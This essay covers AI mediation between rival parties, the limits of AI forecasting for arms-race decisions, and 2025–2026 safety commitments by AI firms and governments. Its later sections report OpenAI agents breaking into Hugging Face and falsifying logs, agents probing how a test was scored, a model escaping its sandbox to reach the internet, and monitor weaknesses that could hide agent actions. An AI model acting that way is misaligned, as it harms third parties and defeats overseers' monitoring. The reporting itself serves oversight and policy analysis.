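Forethought's design for automated negotiation puts a neutral system between the two agents, called delegates. Each side tells its delegate openly what it wants, and the delegate asks about anything important it is unsure of. Both delegates then share confidential information with the neutral system, which searches for a deal. Each delegate brings the proposal back to its side and explains what it would take to get more. The neutral system could filter out hidden commands, although it would then become the obvious target for them.

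A trusted third party would run the neutral system. When the stakes were higher, the parties might instead use cryptographic protection and code that both could read. Forethought says the security that high-stakes negotiations need isn't possible today. No one knows how to ensure that a delegate pursues its owner's lasting interests instead of telling the owner what they want to hear. Forethought suggests practising on questions such as where to set an office thermostat.

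Forethought also admits that, because of "impossibility theorems", a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. The best-known theorem of this kind comes from the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who published it in 1983. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure that any price would suit both. Under fairly general conditions, they proved that no procedure can do all of the following:

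- produce a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does
- give neither side a reason to lie
- leave both sides willing to take part
- work without money from outside.

Suppose a van is worth either $1,000 or $9,000 to its seller, and either $3,000 or $11,000 to a buyer. Each knows their own figure and thinks the other's two possible figures are equally likely. They report their figures privately to a mediator, who recommends a sale whenever the buyer's figure is higher.

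| | Buyer reports $3,000 | Buyer reports $11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $1,000 | Sale at $3,000 | Sale at a price *P* |
| Seller reports $9,000 | No sale | Sale at $9,000 |

The prices of $3,000 and $9,000 in the table are the ones that best discourage lying, but a buyer who values the van at $11,000 can still claim to value it at only $3,000. Half the time he gets the van for $3,000, a gain of $8,000, and otherwise he gets nothing, so the lie is worth $4,000 on average. If he tells the truth, he pays *P* half the time and $9,000 the other half. Telling the truth is therefore worth at least $4,000 on average only if *P* is $5,000 or less. By the same reasoning, a seller who values the van at $1,000 will tell the truth only if *P* is at least $7,000, so no price satisfies both conditions.

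The mediator in this example is completely honest, but its honesty doesn't remove the reason to lie. It could remove that reason by letting the buyer pay $5,000 and the seller receive $7,000, but someone else would have to supply the $2,000 difference. Or it could set *P* at $6,000 and randomly refuse to recommend one in six of the other two kinds of sale. It would then lose some good deals to keep people truthful, much as the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model must sometimes quit.

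The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know that a particular deal would suit them both. In the earlier example of states A and B, A needed at least 45 and B could concede at least 75 whatever its cost of racing. A mediator could propose 60 without asking B anything, although A might still hold out for more.

Provably honest delegates might also avoid the problem, since the theorem assumes that people can lie about what an item is worth to them. If the buyer's delegate knew that the van was worth $11,000 to him and had to tell the mediator when asked, the buyer couldn't claim that it was worth $3,000. But he could give his delegate the false figure at the outset, and the delegate would honestly repeat it. Forethought aims more modestly to make lying rarely worthwhile, not very profitable, or hard to time well.

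### How evenly AI mediators treat the parties

Kydd's theory explains why a mediator's preferences matter, but researchers have only begun to measure the leanings of AI mediators. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine neglected minorities. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total on average, and the first group statements gave them the same weight. Their weight rose to 36% after participants criticized the statements.

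The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of its nine questions, opinions in different groups tended to move the same way. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which people moved. This is reassuring, but with only about 126 group discussions to compare, they could have missed a modest effect.

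An AI mediator may also treat parties unequally because of the language they use. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that a model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language. If a mediator misread one government's position papers more often than its rival's, its proposals would suit that government less well, even if it gave both sides' preferences equal weight.

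A model may also favour one side's version of the facts. *This Land is Your, My Land*, a study of territorial disputes, found that models may give different answers about who owns a territory depending on the language they are asked in. A mediator built on one of the Chinese models that Hollinsworth and colleagues found to tell political falsehoods could hardly be neutral in a dispute over the same subjects.

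None of the mediation trials above measured whether a model favours the company that built it. Researchers could test this by making the developer a party to a dispute and then swapping the names, as described earlier.

Delegates can produce unequal results even when the mediator is fair. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, some agents did far better than others because they had better instructions. Every agent used the same model, so the competition can't show how much a stronger model would help. A state with weaker AI might insist that both delegates run on the same model, but it would still need people who could instruct its delegate well.

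### Steering people with true statements

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A mediator this persuasive might be able to steer rivals without lying to them.

In the example of A and B, a mediator that favoured A could propose giving it 74, just inside the range that suits both states. A would gain 29 from the deal and B would gain 1, so the mediator could truthfully tell both that they would do better by accepting than by racing. It could also tell B at length about the accidents that racing might cause and mention them only briefly to A, and a lie detector would not detect this favouritism because the mediator would not be lying.

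B's best protection is to know what else the mediator could have proposed. The two states could require the mediator to show both the full range of workable deals before it recommends one, and to give both the same arguments in writing. B's delegate would then notice that a share of 60 would have divided the gains equally. But showing the range would reveal each side's limits to the other, and rivals usually want a mediator to keep those secret.

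An AI that joins a conversation doesn't always change people's minds. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online discussion an assistant that only suggested how to phrase messages. That person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. Because people could ignore the suggestions, which covered only wording, the results are weak evidence about mediators that try to persuade.

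### From volunteers to rivals

There is very little evidence from diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers and found 12 that evaluated AI in statecraft or something close to it. Seven of these used strategy games such as Diplomacy. The other five dealt with war games, military decisions, territorial disputes and international events, and none was a trial of mediation between states.

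In one project, AI helped negotiators prepare for climate talks by drafting questions and pointing out neglected views. The founders of the start-up that helped run it describe the project in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025), but the project wasn't a controlled trial. For *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), Ma, Su and colleagues interviewed 13 people who negotiate for humanitarian organisations in conflict zones. The negotiators wanted help analysing cases and generating ideas, but worried about confidentiality and bias.

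AI models have done poorly in tests of their advice on real conflicts. For *AI on the Frontline* (2025), Freeman and Bussemaker asked six leading models for advice on situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on ending conflicts, scored the answers. They judged the advice dangerous because the models hadn't first asked the basic questions a human mediator would ask. When IFIT repeated the test a year later, the models had improved, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points (*AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, 2026). These tests measured single answers to a written request, so a system designed to question both parties might do better.

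Success with volunteers might not carry over to rivals. Citizens who think prisons are too full have little reason to hide their view, but a military that fears losing a race has strong reason to hide its fear. A seller who accepts a bad deal loses at most $3 and answers to nobody, while a minister must defend the deal at home. The trials also ended once people agreed, so they couldn't show whether anyone would keep an agreement after breaking it became profitable. Pozniak and Sania note that simulations of diplomacy rarely consider how long an agreement lasts.

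Researchers could remove some of these limits cheaply. They could repeat the jersey dispute with sellers who alone know what each outcome is worth to them, let the sellers tell the mediator whatever they like, and count how often they lie. They could then give one side a chance to break the deal for a larger bonus. Evidence about states would have to come from states that tried AI mediation in minor disputes, and Pozniak and Sania warn that governments are least willing to release records of their real negotiations.

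## AI forecasts of where a race leads

A mediator can't help rivals who expect to gain by racing. Davidson hoped that honest AI systems would show them where the race leads. By September 2026, AI systems could compete with the best human forecasters on questions whose answers become known within a few months. Their forecasts on the questions rivals need to ask are harder to test, because most of those questions will never have an answer that anyone can check.

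### The forecasts an agreement needs

Suppose states A and B are deciding whether to let AI systems choose military targets without an officer's approval. To compare its options, each state needs a forecast for every combination of the two states' choices, with a probability and a date. A warning that "the race will end badly" would be of little use for this. The table gives invented forecasts for the end of 2035. "Losing control" means that neither government could take the decisions back from its AI systems.

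| Who delegates | Both lose control | A gains a lasting lead | B gains a lasting lead | Neither leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| Only A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only B | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The date in a forecast matters as much as the probability. A 30% risk by 2035 may not persuade a minister to act if she expects to leave office in 2028. If nearly all of the risk falls after 2033, the states have time to build an inspection system first.

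### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

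Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster gives all ten a 50% chance and scores 0.25. Another gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. It gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them happens. Its average score is better, at 0.16. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful because its forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

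The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster that believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, but a worse score of 0.25 if it reports 90%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general rule that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its real beliefs. A system trained on Brier scores therefore has no incentive to exaggerate, unlike a mediator whose developers reward it for every agreement. But this holds only if somebody eventually scores the forecast.

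### Why nobody can score most of the table

Only one row of the table will come true. If both states delegate, nobody will learn what would have happened if A had held back. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) explain in *ForecastBench-Sim* that forecasting tests usually can't score "what if" questions for this reason. And the row that comes true will happen only once. If both states delegate and keep control, a forecaster that gave a 30% chance of losing control scores better (0.09) than one that gave 60% (0.36), even though the second may have been right about the risk and the states lucky. The result would also arrive in 2035, too late to help anyone choose a forecaster.

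A forecast can also be correct and still mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post, gives the example of asking whether the American economy will do badly in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. They might win because the economy is already bad, so the answer could be yes even if their victory does no harm. Similarly, states might hold back from delegating because their AI is poor. If they usually fall behind, that doesn't show that holding back would make A fall behind.

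A forecaster could reduce this problem by specifying the other relevant facts, such as how good A's AI is. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports at least one company that tries something similar, but no study of how well it works.

### The record on short questions

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its dataset questions concern figures such as share prices, while its market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model (lower is better).

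By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically tied with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its ranking can be based on questions that resolve within weeks.

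The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares people and AI systems on different questions and adjusts statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters object to this, and that one expects an AI system to pass them by chance because developers enter so many. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Around April 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the Brier score on market questions, where lower is better, at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

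ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than this price and none had clearly done better. A and B would have no such price to copy, because traders could know little about their secret military systems.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a more direct comparison. Ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best AI entrants answered the same 99 questions about events between January and May 2026. Metaculus reported that the professionals, as a team, led by 1.25 points a question, a gap that could be due to chance. A year earlier they had led by 20. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the actual outcome a 61% chance beats one who gives it 50% by 20 points, while a forecaster who gives it 50.6% wins by 1.25. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still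 beat every AI.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the forecasts extended only four months ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting start-up, thinks that people still do better over several years, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

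### From short questions to the outcome of a race

Researchers can score AI models' answers to "what if" questions in Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations build cities, trade, form alliances and fight. They copy a saved game, change one thing and play both versions on. Lee and colleagues also used the game to test how accuracy falls as models forecast further ahead. They gave AI models a report on turn 60 and asked them to predict later values, such as how many cities a civilisation would have. The models' average error was nearly five times as large 210 turns ahead as it was 30 turns ahead.

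*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested how well eleven models could predict the effects of changes such as adding money to a treasury or altering one civilisation's attitude to another. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance. But in the main test, all eleven predicted its size less accurately than a forecaster that assumed no effect. They tended to overestimate effects, even for changes that the researchers had designed to do almost nothing. The model that best forecast ordinary quantities was no better than chance at ranking civilisations by traits such as aggression. Such a model might forecast B's military budget well and still misjudge how B would respond if A held back.

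The errors also affected the models' advice. One model told a player to raise taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, which slowed the player's research. The same model predicted the effects of changes much better when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and past patterns, but nobody has such a manual for a race between states.

More capable models may make worse forecasts when fast growth suddenly stops. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) compared forecasts from about 30 models in the strategy game Freeciv and on real data that included measles outbreaks, American house prices and hyperinflation. In Freeciv, the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The more capable models detected rapid growth and extended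 it too far. One model's response mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but the model still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

A race in AI could follow the same pattern, with rapid growth until a chip shortage, an accident or a treaty interrupts it. The Brier score doesn't show how large this kind of error is. If the question is whether prices will pass a certain level, a wrong answer adds at most one point to the score, whether the model's price estimate is too high by a factor of two or a million. A and B should therefore also ask a forecaster for ranges of dates and quantities, and check its record on those.

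### Disagreement about AI progress

AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, it cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics.

Some experts think the forecasters may have been unlucky, and that progress might return to a more ordinary pace. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a single mistake could have made many forecasts wrong. Others think the forecasters' usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened before, fails for AI. They would rely more on "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

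An AI forecaster shared by rivals A and B would have to choose how to handle their different assumptions before it could give them a date. Suppose A expects superintelligent military AI in 2029 and B expects it in 2050. The average is about 2040, a date neither has any reason to believe. They could instead ask the system to forecast under each side's assumptions in turn. But researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a system asked to assume fast progress just raises all its AI estimates without working out the implications. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

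### One forecast and three different games

Even if both states accept every figure in the table of forecasts, they may disagree about what to do, because the figures don't determine how much a lasting lead is worth. In the next table, each state values an outcome in which neither leads at 50, and losing control or falling behind at 0. The table shows what each choice is worth to A, depending on how much A values a lead.

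| Value of a lead | Both hold back | Only A delegates | Both delegate | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 48 | 21 | Assurance game |
| 100 | 50 | 80 | 35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 50 | 120 | 52.5 | Deadlock |

The same forecast can therefore put A in any of the three games described earlier. As in the example of a race to superintelligence, a high enough risk of losing control would make A hold back if B does. That risk would have to exceed about 17% if A values a lead at 60, but 50% if A values it at 100.

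### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If A and B respond to the 30% forecast by testing their systems more carefully, the risk might fall to 10%, and the forecaster would seem to have exaggerated. If they decide not to delegate, critics can claim there was never any danger, and nobody can check whether the forecast was accurate.

A forecast can also cause what it predicts. Suppose both states value a lead at 60. By the figures above, each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 91% likely to do so. If a trusted forecaster announces a 99% chance that each will hold back, both do, and the forecast is accurate. A forecast of 1% would be just as accurate, because both would delegate. A forecast of 80% would be wrong, because it is below the threshold and both would still delegate.

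A forecaster that understood this could honestly predict either restraint or a race, because either prediction would bring about the outcome it described. Both would earn the same Brier score, so training a system only for accuracy would not teach it to favor restraint. Somebody would have to tell it which to predict, and it would then be influencing the states' decision as well as predicting it. The states could avoid much of this problem by asking only what would follow from each combination of choices, not which combination they will choose.

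### Accepting a forecast that favours a rival

In the earlier bargaining example, a shared estimate of the odds made a deal possible, but the estimate also affects how the rivals split the income. If the forecaster lowers its estimate of A's chance of winning from 60% to 50%, A can expect 10 less from racing and has a weaker claim to a large share. A therefore has a reason to dispute the forecast even if A privately believes it.

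It could easily find grounds to do so. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. A could claim that B had planted stories to influence the result. States may also prefer to keep a good forecaster to themselves. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the American-market forecasting start-up Preseen worried that "maybe Russia or China has better systems".

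Cheap forecasts make it easier for a rival to collect many and publish only the one that suits it. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars, Hindustan Times reports. Suppose honest AI systems' estimates of A's chance of winning average 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If A consults 20 systems and publishes only the most favourable estimate, it can expect that estimate to be about 65%. If B also consults 20 and publishes the estimate most favourable to itself, it can expect to put A's chance at about 35%. The published forecasts would then differ by about 30 points, even though every system was honest.

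They could prevent this by choosing one forecaster and the exact questions before seeing any answers, and agreeing to publish the first result. They could choose the forecaster by its record of predicting events that neither side controls, much as the test-ban seismologists practised on earthquakes. Both might agree to this before either knew whom the forecast would favour. But a state with a secret weapon would expect the forecaster to underestimate it, and would have to reveal the weapon or accept a forecast it knew was wrong.

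## Restraint agreements among AI firms and states in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies, and later the United States and China, made promises about safety and human control. Most of the companies' promises were to let outsiders examine their work. Only one promise, made between two presidents, limits which decisions AI may make, and nobody has published its text.

### What the companies promised

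In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. But if every company adopted this rule, only a company with a significant lead over all the others would ever pause, and in a close race none would.

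In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, the only one it could carry out without a rival's agreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

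On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

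Meanwhile, the companies were handing more of their own work to AI. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, so the figure doesn't show that they have lost control of it. Anthropic used its own models to decide which work Claude led. If the same models rated both months, the low figure for February suggests that they didn't classify work as led by Claude indiscriminately. But no outsider has published a comparable figure for OpenAI or Google, and rivals who wanted to cap this share would first have to agree on how to measure it.

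### What the evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have worked with these companies before, on narrower terms. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who studies the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, which chose METR and invited it in, a bank can't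 choose its regulator or send the examiners home.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier would see more information and could publish without approval.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will send six people for four months to look for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

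| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's models and safety practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | Employees may speak to METR as to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that would be infeasible or insecure to share, or would reveal intellectual property |
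| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. This right partly addresses the problem of interpreting silence, because readers at least learn that a question went unanswered.

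The other three agreements are also narrow:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
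- Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. She thinks evaluators need to talk to employees because employees can tell them what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

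In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. But he argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the terms as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the pledge. Neither Altman nor Amodei had defined employee-like access when they made their promises, so each company could later decide what it had promised.

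A company that admits evaluators doesn't have to slow down, so its rivals gain little by refusing to do the same. The arrangement could still help with a later restraint agreement, because METR now works inside two rival companies and could become the kind of trusted third party that Coe and Vaynman suggested. It would need the same access at both, but OpenAI has given it access to only one training run.

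It would also have to keep both companies' secrets safe. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed what outside investigators can do after an incident. According to VOA, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

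The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a rival had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked anyone, OpenAI might have honestly but wrongly said no, like Alder's system without the Singapore records.

METR and Redwood Research published the findings of their investigation in late August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face's own records could help to show that a break-in had happened, but investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to explain it. Because the agents had been running in OpenAI's test, the investigators depended on OpenAI for a complete record, and falsified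 logs made that record harder to check.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI's staff. Their technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired. The three said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise on evaluators. The dismissals show that a company can remove the people who best understand what an investigator needs, though they don't prove that OpenAI was retreating from its promise.

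Testing the finished model would not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development, while evaluators have traditionally tested a model shortly before its public release. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs, which an evaluator who receives only the model can't check.

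Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but other victims may not. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It found these incidents by reviewing its own records. Victims that don't notice a breach depend on OpenAI to look for it, recognise it and decide to report it. A restraint agreement that relied on companies to report their own violations would have the same weakness.

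### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

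OpenAI paused training for 11 days but did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October. A rival that had paused at the same time and promised to wait for that announcement would have been idle for 33 days. An agreement to pause would therefore need some outside sign that training had restarted, such as the data centre's power use.

No outsider decided whether it was safe to resume, either. On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

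The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without a promise from its rivals. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since escaped agents can harm the company as well as everyone else, and it stopped only until it had made repairs. A pause long enough for OpenAI to lose its lead would be a harder test of whether a company will stop without such a promise.

### Competition law and audit laws

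Amodei's second step, coordination among companies, might break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law for an agreement between competitors. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly for safety reasons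 would be making a similar argument. European Union law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, although it exempts some that benefit consumers.

These rules apply only to agreements, so Anthropic can admit evaluators and OpenAI can pause training on its own. Companies can usually agree on safety standards too, if each remains free to compete. Alder and Birch's promise to keep human approval is a less clear case. It would slow both firms, but they could argue that it gives clients a better service by preventing mistakes. Their inspector should report only breaches, because revealing each firm's trades could help them collude.

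The White House's encouragement would not necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave the oil companies no immunity. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. A law requiring all of them to slow down would remove the problem, since they would not be agreeing among themselves.

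A law could also require audits that companies now accept voluntarily. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and disclose how much outsiders helped assess a new model's risks. As signed, the law did not require developers to hire an independent auditor. An earlier California bill would have required this, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

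California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can't end the suit by narrowing an evaluator's contract. But the suit concerns the incidents and the company's safety culture, so a victory for the state would not necessarily give evaluators more access.

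### The United States and China

After a summit in September, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

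Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a week to identify its agents, so even with a perfect reporting law, a government could not have notified its rival sooner.

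The channel deals with accidents that neither side wants, so each has a reason to use it even if the race continues. A state has less reason to use it to admit an incident that would reveal a secret project. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He said China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

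Before the leaders met again in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. This was the closest any rivals came in 2026 to an agreement limiting delegation, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement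 released after the talks.

Bessent gave a broad version, in which humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and a narrow one, in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an air campaign but let software choose all 5,000 targets, the campaign would satisfy the narrow version but break the broad one. Even if an officer had to approve each target, one who did so in two seconds would arguably be "involved".

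Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations without clear limits on which decisions humans must make. He said China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

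Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why it was easy to reach. Neither leader is likely to want software to start a war on its own, so each might reserve that decision for humans whatever the other did. The two states compete to make faster decisions during a war, and only the broad version would restrain that. Trump said after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". Someone who values a lead that highly has preferences closer to those in deadlock than to those in an assurance game, and would have little reason to accept the broad version if it slowed the armed forces.

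### Verification, enforcement and delegation

The table sets out how far each promise had gone by late November 2026.

| Commitment | Who verifies it | What follows a breach | Does it limit delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
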